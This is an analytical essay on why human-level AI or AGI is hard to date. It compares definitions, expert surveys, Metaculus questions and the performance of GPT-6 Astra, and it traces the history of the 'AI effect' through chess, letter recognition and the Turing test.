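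For example, a rule that turns ten yes-or-no facts into one yes-or-no verdict has to give a verdict for each of the 2^10, or 1,024, ways the facts can combine. There are therefore 2^1,024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits, and no one could learn more than a tiny fraction of them. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of verdicts, which a learner could only memorise, and failing to predict a random list hardly shows a lack of intelligence. Chess is a better example for LeCun, because it is full of patterns and people care about it, yet they are still bad at it.

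Even so, people can be bad at chess and still have general intelligence. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports the usual reply, that people are generalists, especially compared with a calculator. "General" can be a matter of degree, like "strong". A forecaster could also drop the word and ask when machines will be able to do what people do, however specialised those abilities turn out to be.

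LeCun and his co-authors end up proposing a quite similar goal, which they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. It would be able to learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI, and someone could reasonably ask when it will arrive. They would be happy for it to consist of many specialised systems, such as one that predicts how proteins fold and another that does laundry, so it might well arrive in pieces. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks, but they don't say what speed would qualify.

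Goertzel's remark that the human level is an arbitrary point needs a similar qualification, because an arbitrary point can still be reached on a particular day, as the age of eighteen is. Human-level AI is hard to date because ability, unlike age, isn't a single number.

### A poor goal for research

Some critics focus on whether anyone should aim for AGI, rather than on whether its arrival can be dated. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think the term makes worse. The most relevant here is the illusion of consensus, in which researchers wrongly assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Vague goals also lead to bad science, because it is hard to refute a claim of progress towards something nobody has defined. In another trap, which they call generality debt, engineers who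 describe a tool as general can put off deciding what it is for, and then nobody knows under what conditions to test it.

The other three are more political. Researchers may treat a choice about values as a technical matter, adopt a goal because it attracts money, or leave out other disciplines and the people their products will affect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend replacing the one grand goal with many specific ones, chosen by a wider group of people.

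They concede that they can't rule out keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. But they point out that people often like AGI as a goal because it offers a single vision for the whole field. They want to get rid of that single vision, and they think the word will attract hype however carefully researchers use it.

This is a decent argument about research policy, but it has little bearing on whether human-level AI will exist in 2100, because people sometimes achieve goals they shouldn't have had. If funders took the advice, fewer people would try to build human-level AI, and it might come later.

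### Clear cases and borderline cases

The most obvious reply to all these critics is that vague words can still have clear cases. Nobody can name the second at which a person grows up, but a newborn isn't an adult and a forty-year-old is. Sensible people can disagree about the borderline cases in between. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a man of 180 centimetres, who may or may not count as tall.

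A pocket calculator is clearly not human-level, and a machine that did every job better than the best human would clearly be at least human-level. If such a machine existed in 2100, even people who had argued bitterly about GPT-6 Astra could agree that the forecast had come true.

Anyone who gives this reply has to give up on an exact date. Instead, there would be a period in which people could reasonably say either that human-level AI had arrived or that it hadn't. That period would have no exact beginning either, because "borderline case" has borderline cases of its own, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of vagueness. The question of whether human-level AI will arrive by 2030 might therefore have no right answer, even if the same question about 2100 does.

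How much the choice of definition matters depends on how far apart in time the different definitions of AGI are met. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, all of them would have been met at about the same time. Because progress has been uneven, they could be met many years apart. She thinks vague words can be useful, as "love" and "justice" are, but she compares AGI to a cloud, which people can point to from far away but can't use as a landmark once they are inside it, where she thinks today's systems are.

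This is the best argument for the view that there is no single invention. It also implies that whether human-level AI exists might not have a definite answer even in 2100. Suppose that by then machines had outdone every scientist for decades but still couldn't be left in charge of a toddler. People might disagree about whether the machines were human-level, and no further facts about them would settle it.

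### Tests and levels

A forecaster can replace the vague term "human-level" with a written test, just as the law sets an age at which someone becomes an "adult". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a cutoff among the borderline cases preserves more of a word's ordinary use than one among the clear cases, which is why eighteen works as an age of adulthood and four wouldn't.

By this standard, OpenAI and Microsoft chose a poor definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite reports that the two companies agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The condition is precise enough, but a fairly narrow program might meet it with enough customers, while a highly intelligent one might fail to meet it if OpenAI gave it away.

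Forecasters can predict when AI will pass a written test, but people can still deny that the test measures what they care about. After Astra's near-perfect score, for example, the organisers of ARC-AGI-3 pointed out that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Forecasters could instead give a date for each of several levels. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes levels proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind, which run from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". People could then agree that a machine had reached one level while they argued about the next. But forecasters who did this would be accepting most of the critics' argument, since there would no longer be one invention to wait for. They would also still have to deal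 with uneven abilities. A machine might be superhuman at proofs but very bad at housework, and someone would have to decide its level.

### What 2026 adds

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a company's declaration of AGI would have no consequences for how anyone else should act. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, Greg Brockman left it to users to decide whether the model qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that no contract depended on the term any more and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI is now a marketing term. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim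 of AGI in its launch materials, although it could have measured Astra against the definition in its own Charter.

The argument that followed is only weak evidence for the critics' view. People who believe in a definite threshold would also expect an argument if Astra hadn't reached it, because a company has good commercial reasons to announce AGI early. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and thinks such a dispute was 95 per cent likely if there is no single threshold and 80 per cent likely if there is one. The dispute should raise her confidence in the critics' view only to about 54 per cent. If people were still arguing about a machine that outdid them at nearly everything, that would be much stronger evidence.

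When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it in about a day, because mathematicians already agreed on what a proof had to establish. In the same week, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and LeCun disagreed. No check could have settled their disagreement because they had no shared standard. People can agree quickly that a machine has done something remarkable if they have said beforehand what would count. They haven't yet done so for most of the abilities that make up human-level intelligence.

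## How far the date depends on the definition

People who give different dates for human-level AI may disagree about the future, or they may be picturing different machines. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives the clearest measurement of how much the wording can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116.

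### Every task and every occupation

In the first question, Sandkühler and colleagues asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the second, they asked about full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that could do a surgeon's work would therefore count even if no hospital bought it.

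Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that any researcher contradicted herself. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 1,714 responses on HLMI and 774 on full automation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, respondents were assigned to the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs on average. The gap must therefore come mostly from the questions. It was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke. For the December 2024 survey, Portfolio reports dates of 2042 and 2098, which are still 56 years apart.

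The gap is strange because full automation seems to follow from HLMI. If machines can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than she can, they can presumably do her job. Those tasks seem to include deciding what to do next and noticing when a plan is failing. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and its probability by any given year should be at least as high.

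Sandkühler and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest several explanations. One is that they told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the other group may have allowed for wars and depressions. This probably explains little of the gap, because a permanent disaster would have to be about as likely each year as human-level AI itself to make such a difference.

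The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, the second group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. The most common suggestions were computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 responses, so many researchers seem to have expected work like their own to be automated last.

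Respondents may also have misread the second question. They could have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or given a date for when employers would actually use the machines. The second mistake is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the people who checked it did not correct the mistake.

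Forecasts by the blogger Scott Alexander suggest roughly how much this mistake could matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives even odds that by 2034 an AI will be intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He separately gives even odds that it will then take less than ten years for AI to actually do half of those jobs. If the survey respondents thought about adoption as he does, confusing capability with adoption would explain about ten of the 69 years.

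The statistical method probably makes the gap larger than the difference in opinion. The dates for a 10 per cent chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the 50 per cent dates depend on fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then combining the curves, and both steps require judgement. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually no more than fifty years ahead. For them, any date as late as 2116 comes from extending the curve past the last date for which they gave a probability.

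AI Impacts averages the curves, which can give a doubtful minority a lot of influence. If 20 per cent of researchers see almost no chance of full automation this century, the others have to average 62.5 per cent before the overall figure reaches 50 per cent. If 40 per cent are doubtful, the others have to average 83 per cent, which could take decades longer. Moderately more doubt about the last few jobs could therefore make the date much later. The survey is good evidence that researchers find "every occupation" harder than "every task", but weaker evidence that the difference is 69 years.

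People outside the field also seem to be more cautious about jobs. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Anthropic, found that 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. Both answers can be right, since many people do physical work and a Nobel-level discovery might take only one unusual ability. People also know their own jobs in detail, including the small things a machine would have to get right.

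### What the definitions require

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which tasks they cover and which people they compare the machine with. HLMI, full automation of labour and the coffee test all cover physical work. According to Scientific American, the coffee test is often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Most other definitions cover only mental work.

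Under OpenAI's Charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The definition doesn't exclude physical work or specify how to measure "most", so a machine that did all the world's office work but no manual work might meet it if people measured work by wages but not if they measured it by hours. A system that needed a person to direct it at every step wouldn't qualify however good its work was, because it wouldn't be highly autonomous.

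The levels from Google DeepMind are more precise about ability. As the AGI Society points out, they separate how many things a system can do from how well it does them. For a general system, the range is a wide one of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The levels of performance are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult
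- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question. For example, a machine's English prose is compared with that of people fluent in English, not that of all adults. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds, because nobody is skilled at everything.

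The LEAP definition sets the bar at 90th-percentile professionals and covers 90 per cent of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, which makes it roughly DeepMind's Expert level with stricter conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute sets the benchmark at professionals' 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise if people later work better with AI's help. The cost limit is generous. If an accountant costs $60 an hour, the machine could cost up to $300 for the same hour's work.

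The word "every" probably does more than the percentages to make this definition hard to meet. Suppose there are 400 such occupations and a machine has a 99 per cent chance of passing in each. If the chances were independent, it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of passing in all of them (0.99 to the power of 400). The chances aren't independent, because a machine that can do one office job can usually do others, but one occupation that machines still fail in could delay AGI for years.

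A footnote to the institute's post gives a different definition, a commercial system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The post doesn't explain the difference. The definition in the main text is much more detailed and probably the one to use, but anyone quoting the panel's median year of 2050 should check which definition applies to it.

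Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI compares machines with ordinary people instead of professionals, which lowers the standard, but a machine that fails even one ordinary mental task doesn't qualify. The similar Turing-AGI Test, described in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, lets a judge design any task without revealing it in advance, so that a company can't train its model for the test.

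Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also compare machines with one person, a well-educated adult, but give the result as a score. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that has shaped most major individually administered intelligence tests since around 2000. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, which contain narrower ones such as induction and associative memory. They take ten of the broad abilities and give each a weight of 10 per cent:

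- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they didn't keep what they had learned from one conversation to the next. A machine with this one weakness and full marks on everything else would still score 90 per cent, although a person who could form no new memories would struggle to hold down almost any job. The ten separate scores are more useful than the total because they show which ability is missing, and researchers can test each one without agreeing on what "general" means.

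These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest. The LEAP definition requires better performance than DeepMind's Competent level, but a machine could meet it and still fail Legg's test because it can't do one unusual task that no employer needs done. HLMI covers far more tasks than LEAP's definition and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person, while LEAP's definition allows it to cost five times as much.

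### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions that replace the idea of AGI with lists of conditions. To count as "weakly general AI", a single system has to:

- pass a typed Turing test of the standard required for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90 per cent on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to
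- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam, from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

The system must be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it is doing in the game, so a company couldn't meet the conditions by combining four unrelated programs.

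The conditions for the first "general AI system" are harder. It has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment
- average at least 90 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75 per cent in each
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

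In late July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the weak version (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the general one (about 1,900). Both forecasts predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. The four-year gap between them is much smaller than the gap between HLMI and full automation, even though only the general version requires a robot.

The weak version's date had moved later since 2025, while AI models were improving quickly. The question's conditions seem to explain this better than growing pessimism among forecasters does. Today's models can easily do school mathematics and work out pronouns, but the question won't resolve until somebody shows that one system also meets the more awkward conditions. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and AI companies have little reason to spend money on an old Atari game. The SAT condition may be even harder to meet, because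 companies train their models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers. A strict reader could therefore decide that no ordinary commercial model will ever qualify.

A forecast date can also move later without the forecaster changing her mind about AI. Suppose that in mid-2025 she thought the question had the same small chance of resolving every month, with a median wait of two years, so her median date was mid-2027. If the question was still unresolved a year later, her median wait would still be two years, and her median date would be mid-2028. Better models would move the date earlier only if she thought AI's lack of ability had been delaying the resolution.

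Metaculus forecasters don't have to give reasons, so nobody can be sure how much each of these explanations contributed. Over a longer period, the forecast dates for both questions moved much earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that forecasts fell from about fifty years away to about five, even for the version that needs a robot. The recent move to a later date for the weak version is poor evidence that progress towards human-level AI has slowed.

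### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

Applying the definitions to a real system shows how much they differ. Astra is the best choice in late 2026 because outsiders have had more time to test it than the newer Claude Fable 5.2. On 10 September, a week after OpenAI began to release Astra, the AGI Society published a comparison of the model with earlier proposals for testing general intelligence.

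The society collected OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which are very uneven. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can operate a computer; and only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. It solved 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles, in fewer actions than the median person. The society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. A stronger, unreleased OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

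In the table, "met" means public evidence shows Astra satisfies the definition, and "not met" means the evidence shows it fails at least one condition. Every other definition is marked "untested", even where the likely result is fairly clear.

| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's 1950 prediction: at most 70% correct identifications after five minutes | Untested | Earlier GPT models met it, but that isn't a result for Astra |
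| Expert tier of the *Nature* comment by Chen and colleagues | Met | They thought weaker models had reached it by early 2026, and Astra's scores in mathematics are higher |
| DeepMind's Emerging level | Met | DeepMind's researchers already gave this level to the chatbots of 2023 |
| DeepMind's Competent level | Untested | No known comparison with skilled adults across enough tasks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Untested | No known search for failures of the length he proposes; Legg thought claims of AGI premature |
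| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Untested | GPT-5 scored 57%; no known full set of scores for Astra |
| LEAP's definition | Untested | No known comparison with 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation; failure is very likely |
| OpenAI's Charter | Not met | Astra doesn't do most physical work, and people still direct much of its other work |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Untested | No known demonstration of all four conditions |
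| Metaculus, general AI | Untested | No known two-hour adversarial test or model car |
| High-level machine intelligence | Not met | Machines can't yet do every physical task; no car drives itself in all conditions |
| Full automation of labour | Not met | The same limits rule out truck driving, among other jobs |

The verdict on the Charter is the most open to argument. If OpenAI meant only work on a computer, "untested" would be fairer, though the condition about autonomy would still be a problem. AI research is probably one of the occupations that AI companies have automated most. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code Anthropic was adding to its codebase in November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour.

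Those figures measure how much of the work machines carry out, not how much they could do alone. Anthropic rates automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), and estimates that over 90 per cent of its AI research work is at level 3 or above. At level 3, the AI "collaborates". Machines that mostly collaborate with people in an occupation have not replaced them. Mollick used a narrower definition than the Charter's, but his verdict on Fable 5.2 was similar: "almost". He thought the model probably couldn't yet run a business consistently on its own.

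The definitions differ on whether one system must have all the required abilities. The HLMI and full automation definitions refer to "machines", so a robot surgeon and a language model could together satisfy them. The Metaculus questions require a single system, so they would remain open even if separate systems from three companies together had all the listed abilities.

Seven of the twelve verdicts are "untested", which weakens any claim that AGI has arrived or that it clearly hasn't. Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. A university could put Astra through the five-minute imitation game in a few weeks, and a research group could reasonably take on testing the ten abilities. The LEAP definition would be much harder to test, because somebody would have to recruit top professionals from hundreds of occupations and compare their work with the machine's.

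Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. He is probably right about any fixed list of questions, since companies can train their systems for it and critics can always ask what it leaves out. Legg's proposal avoids some of these problems because people keep looking for new tasks until they run out of ideas. But it can only show that nobody has found a failure yet, and people would have to agree on how long to look.

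### What people would still disagree about

Agreeing on a definition would settle much of the argument about today's systems. Someone using the *Nature* comment's standard can say that AGI exists, and someone using HLMI can say that it doesn't, while both accept every fact in the table. People using definitions between these two would still disagree, because there are few results for those definitions.

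It would do less to settle the argument about dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

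| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It can't be built | 3.9% |
| Later, or another answer | 30.1% |

The survey is small, so the first figure represents only 23 people and could easily be off by eight percentage points. The definition is also still loose, since respondents may differ about what counts as a wide range or a well-trained person. But this probably doesn't explain everything, because respondents also disagreed about how the technology works. More than half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 per cent thought current methods were enough. The definition mattered too, as only 5.9 per cent thought superintelligence already existed.

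The Anthropic survey allows a rough comparison of how much the answers depend on the question and on who is asked. Among the public, 39 per cent agreed when the question was about a Nobel-level discovery and 5 per cent when it was about their own work, a difference of 34 percentage points. Among Anthropic's staff, 91 per cent agreed on the Nobel-level discovery, 52 points more than the public. The staff may know more about what is coming, or they may be overconfident about their own product. Sacher and colleagues also found that the staff get more out of AI, with 59 per cent saying that it cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of American adults who use AI at work.

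Even with the same definition, the way a question is asked can change a forecast by many years. In the 2023 survey, Sandkühler and colleagues gave some of the HLMI group a set of dates and asked for the probability by each one. They gave the others a set of probabilities and asked for the dates. The combined forecast for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 34 years away with the first form and 17 with the second. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

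Easier definitions don't consistently get earlier dates across different surveys either. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows the machine to be expensive, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI. Yet its experts gave a median year of 2050, even assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, while the researchers in AI Impacts' newest survey gave 2042 for HLMI. In 2012 and 2013, the researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave 2040 to 2050 for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than HLMI. Much of the difference must come from who answered, when they answered and how the question was asked.

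Researchers may not realise how much their forecasts differ. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10 per cent said "a lot" and 44 per cent said "not much", although individual forecasts for that one definition varied widely.

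## Why a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine does it

People can also change their definition of intelligence after a machine has met it. In the 1950s, many people would have said that a computer able to beat the world chess champion could think. When a computer did beat him, in 1997, a common reaction was that chess must not require much thinking. This is called the AI effect. If it happened with every ability, people would never recognise a machine as intelligent, whatever it could do. But people are sometimes right to change their minds, because they have learned something about the task from the machine's success.

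### Where the idea comes from

Turing described the effect in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, we are hardly tempted to call it intelligent. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent because one of them had worked out its rules. He suggested an experiment in which a poor chess player has to tell whether his opponent is another poor player or somebody following written instructions for choosing moves. Turing said the player might find this quite hard, and that he had tried a version of the experiment himself.

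Turing returned to the problem in a 1950 paper. He complained that when you describe how a machine could do something clever, people think the method must be "really rather base" because it is mechanical. His friend Robin Gandy thought Turing wrote the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda", to persuade people to take the behaviour of computers seriously as intelligent.

Later researchers turned the complaint into a joke, and O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, lists versions by date. The earliest is from 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with calling AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. By the 1980s there were several anonymous versions, which don't all mean the same thing. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" (May 1982) is a complaint about what happens to products. "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" (September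 1982) is nearly Turing's point, while "If it works, it isn't AI" (1984) includes no reason.

The best-known version of this idea comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter quoted him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", which is how Garry Kasparov quoted him in 2017. Tesler's wording is about what people will accept as intelligence, rather than which problems belong to a research field, as in Hofstadter's version. He added that people also refuse to count what animals can do as intelligence.

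In 1979, the historian Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already suggested in 1961 that "intelligence" might mean little more than the performances "which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He compared this to how a deep theorem seems trivial once you really understand the proof.

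The line people quote most often, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is attributed to John McCarthy, but nobody has produced a record of it from his lifetime. O'Toole found that books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all credit him and cite the same 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is by Bertrand Meyer in October 2011, just after McCarthy died. McCarthy may well have said it, since many people in his field were saying something similar.

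### Chess

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess. He wrote that because people generally believed good chess required thinking, a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to "further restrict our concept of thinking". In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1979 Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone would need general intelligence, and might therefore get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry.

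Kasparov, the world chess champion, first played IBM's computer Deep Blue in February 1996. In the first game, the computer gave up a pawn for no obvious reason, which struck him as a very human move. He wrote in *Time* magazine that he could "smell" a new kind of intelligence across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later. He lost that game but won the match. In May 1997 he lost the rematch to an improved version, which could examine about 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, he wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent in the way that a programmable alarm clock is.

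Kasparov's change of mind is close to what Turing described. The move looked intelligent to him until he knew how the computer had found it. He isn't a neutral witness, because people who have just lost to a machine have other reasons to think less of it.

Hofstadter changed his mind too, telling *The New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He said Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, because you can play chess without deep thinking, just as you can fly without flapping your wings. The comparison is good but only partly supports him, because aeroplanes do fly, and people didn't narrow the meaning of "flying" to exclude them. Someone could therefore say that Deep Blue did think about chess, only differently. Hofstadter's view is easier to defend if he means only that you can no longer infer from a win at chess what else the winner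 can do.

McCarthy was disappointed for another reason. He had hoped that chess programs would help to explain how people play well while considering only a few moves, and Deep Blue, which relied on examining millions of positions a second, was little help with that. AI researchers used to call chess the *Drosophila* of their field, after the fruit fly from which geneticists learned so much. In a 1997 review for *Science*, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. Although he is famous for complaining about the AI effect, he didn't think Deep Blue was a good example of it.

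### Reading letters

In the early 1980s Hofstadter claimed that the central problem of AI was to say what the letter "a" is. People can recognise an "a" in a typeface they have never seen, in neon or in a child's handwriting, but it is very hard to write down what all these shapes have in common. He thought a program would need general intelligence to handle letters as flexibly as people do.

By the late 1990s, neural networks that LeCun and his colleagues had developed were reading more than a tenth of the cheques in the United States. Banks saw them as cheque-reading equipment, and they didn't have general intelligence. Phones now copy text from photographs, and hardly anyone sees this as a sign that phones can think.

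Part of the explanation is that engineers solved an easier problem than the one Hofstadter described. A cheque reader only has to tell a few characters apart. Hofstadter also wanted a program that could look at a few letters in an unfamiliar style and design the rest of the alphabet to match. People can recognise that these tasks are different without being biased against machines.

Websites once told people from programs by asking visitors to type a row of distorted letters. These puzzles are called CAPTCHAs, and the "T" stands for "Turing test". Their inventors said that anyone who wrote a program to beat them would have solved a hard problem in AI. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read the most difficult ones with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and websites moved on to other tests. It made sense to change the test once programs could pass it, because website owners want to know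 whether a visitor is human and don't much care whether reading distorted letters takes intelligence.

### The Turing test

Many objections to the Turing test are older than any machine that could pass it. Searle published the Chinese room argument in 1980, and the philosopher Ned Block published a version of the lookup-table argument in 1981. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French objected that the test detects only human intelligence, and that it would be far too hard for a machine that hadn't lived a human life. He compared it to a test for flight devised by islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They agree that a machine can fly only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so aeroplanes, bats and bumblebees would all fail.

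Critics like these did not change their standard when GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, because they had never accepted the test. The AI effect applies only to people who accepted it beforehand and then dropped it, and nobody knows how many did. Some of them have a decent reason, since few people would have predicted from Turing's sample questions that small talk and typos would matter so much.

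Others deny that passing matters when a computer does it. In June 2026 a contributor to *History of AI and Internet*, a mailing-list discussion, wrote of language models that "They do NOT think. Rather they COMPUTE." The same person had just defended calling older rule-based programs AI, even if they couldn't learn. Using "AI" this broadly while denying that language models think is consistent with Tesler's wording but not with Hofstadter's.

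### Three explanations

One explanation is pride. When a machine matches an ability that people regard as special to humans, they protect their sense of superiority by deciding that the ability was never so important. Turing noted that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and suspected that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking more than others do.

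Another explanation is that people have learned that a task can be a valid test of intelligence for humans without being one for machines. Human abilities tend to go together, so a chess champion can almost certainly also plan a journey and follow an argument. Deep Blue couldn't do either. People who expected a chess machine to be generally intelligent before 1997 were applying a rule they had learned from humans, and they learned from Deep Blue that the rule doesn't extend to computers.

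The remaining explanation is that successful methods go into products or become fields with their own names, and people stop thinking of them as AI. This has little to do with anyone's opinion of machines. O'Toole gives the example of programs that factorise polynomials and work out integrals. These were an early goal of AI research, but researchers did so well that the work became part of the study of algorithms. It's unlikely that many people felt threatened by these programs.

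The explanations could all be true of different cases, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | When people should change their minds | Who should change most | What they should think of a person who does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride | When they hear that a machine can do it, even if they don't know how | People who think the ability makes humans special | The person's skill matters less than they used to believe |
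| Learning about the task | When they find out how the machine does it | People who understand the method | The person may still be intelligent, because people do it another way |
| Absorption into products | Gradually, as the method becomes ordinary | People who use the product every day | The task still takes intelligence, if anybody asks |

The learning explanation fits Kasparov's second thoughts about the pawn, and the absorption explanation fits the history of algebra programs. Pride is the hardest of the three to identify in historical cases because people rarely give it as their reason. Most of the evidence for it comes from psychology experiments.

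### Experiments on human uniqueness

The best-known experiments are by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin at Stanford, who had noticed that people seemed defensive when talking about a computer's victories at Go. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they began with 20 human attributes. Humans share ten of these with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and having relationships. Two hundred people rated how capable humans and AI were of each. They rated humans as more capable of all 20, even "doing computations", but the gap was much smaller for the shared attributes.

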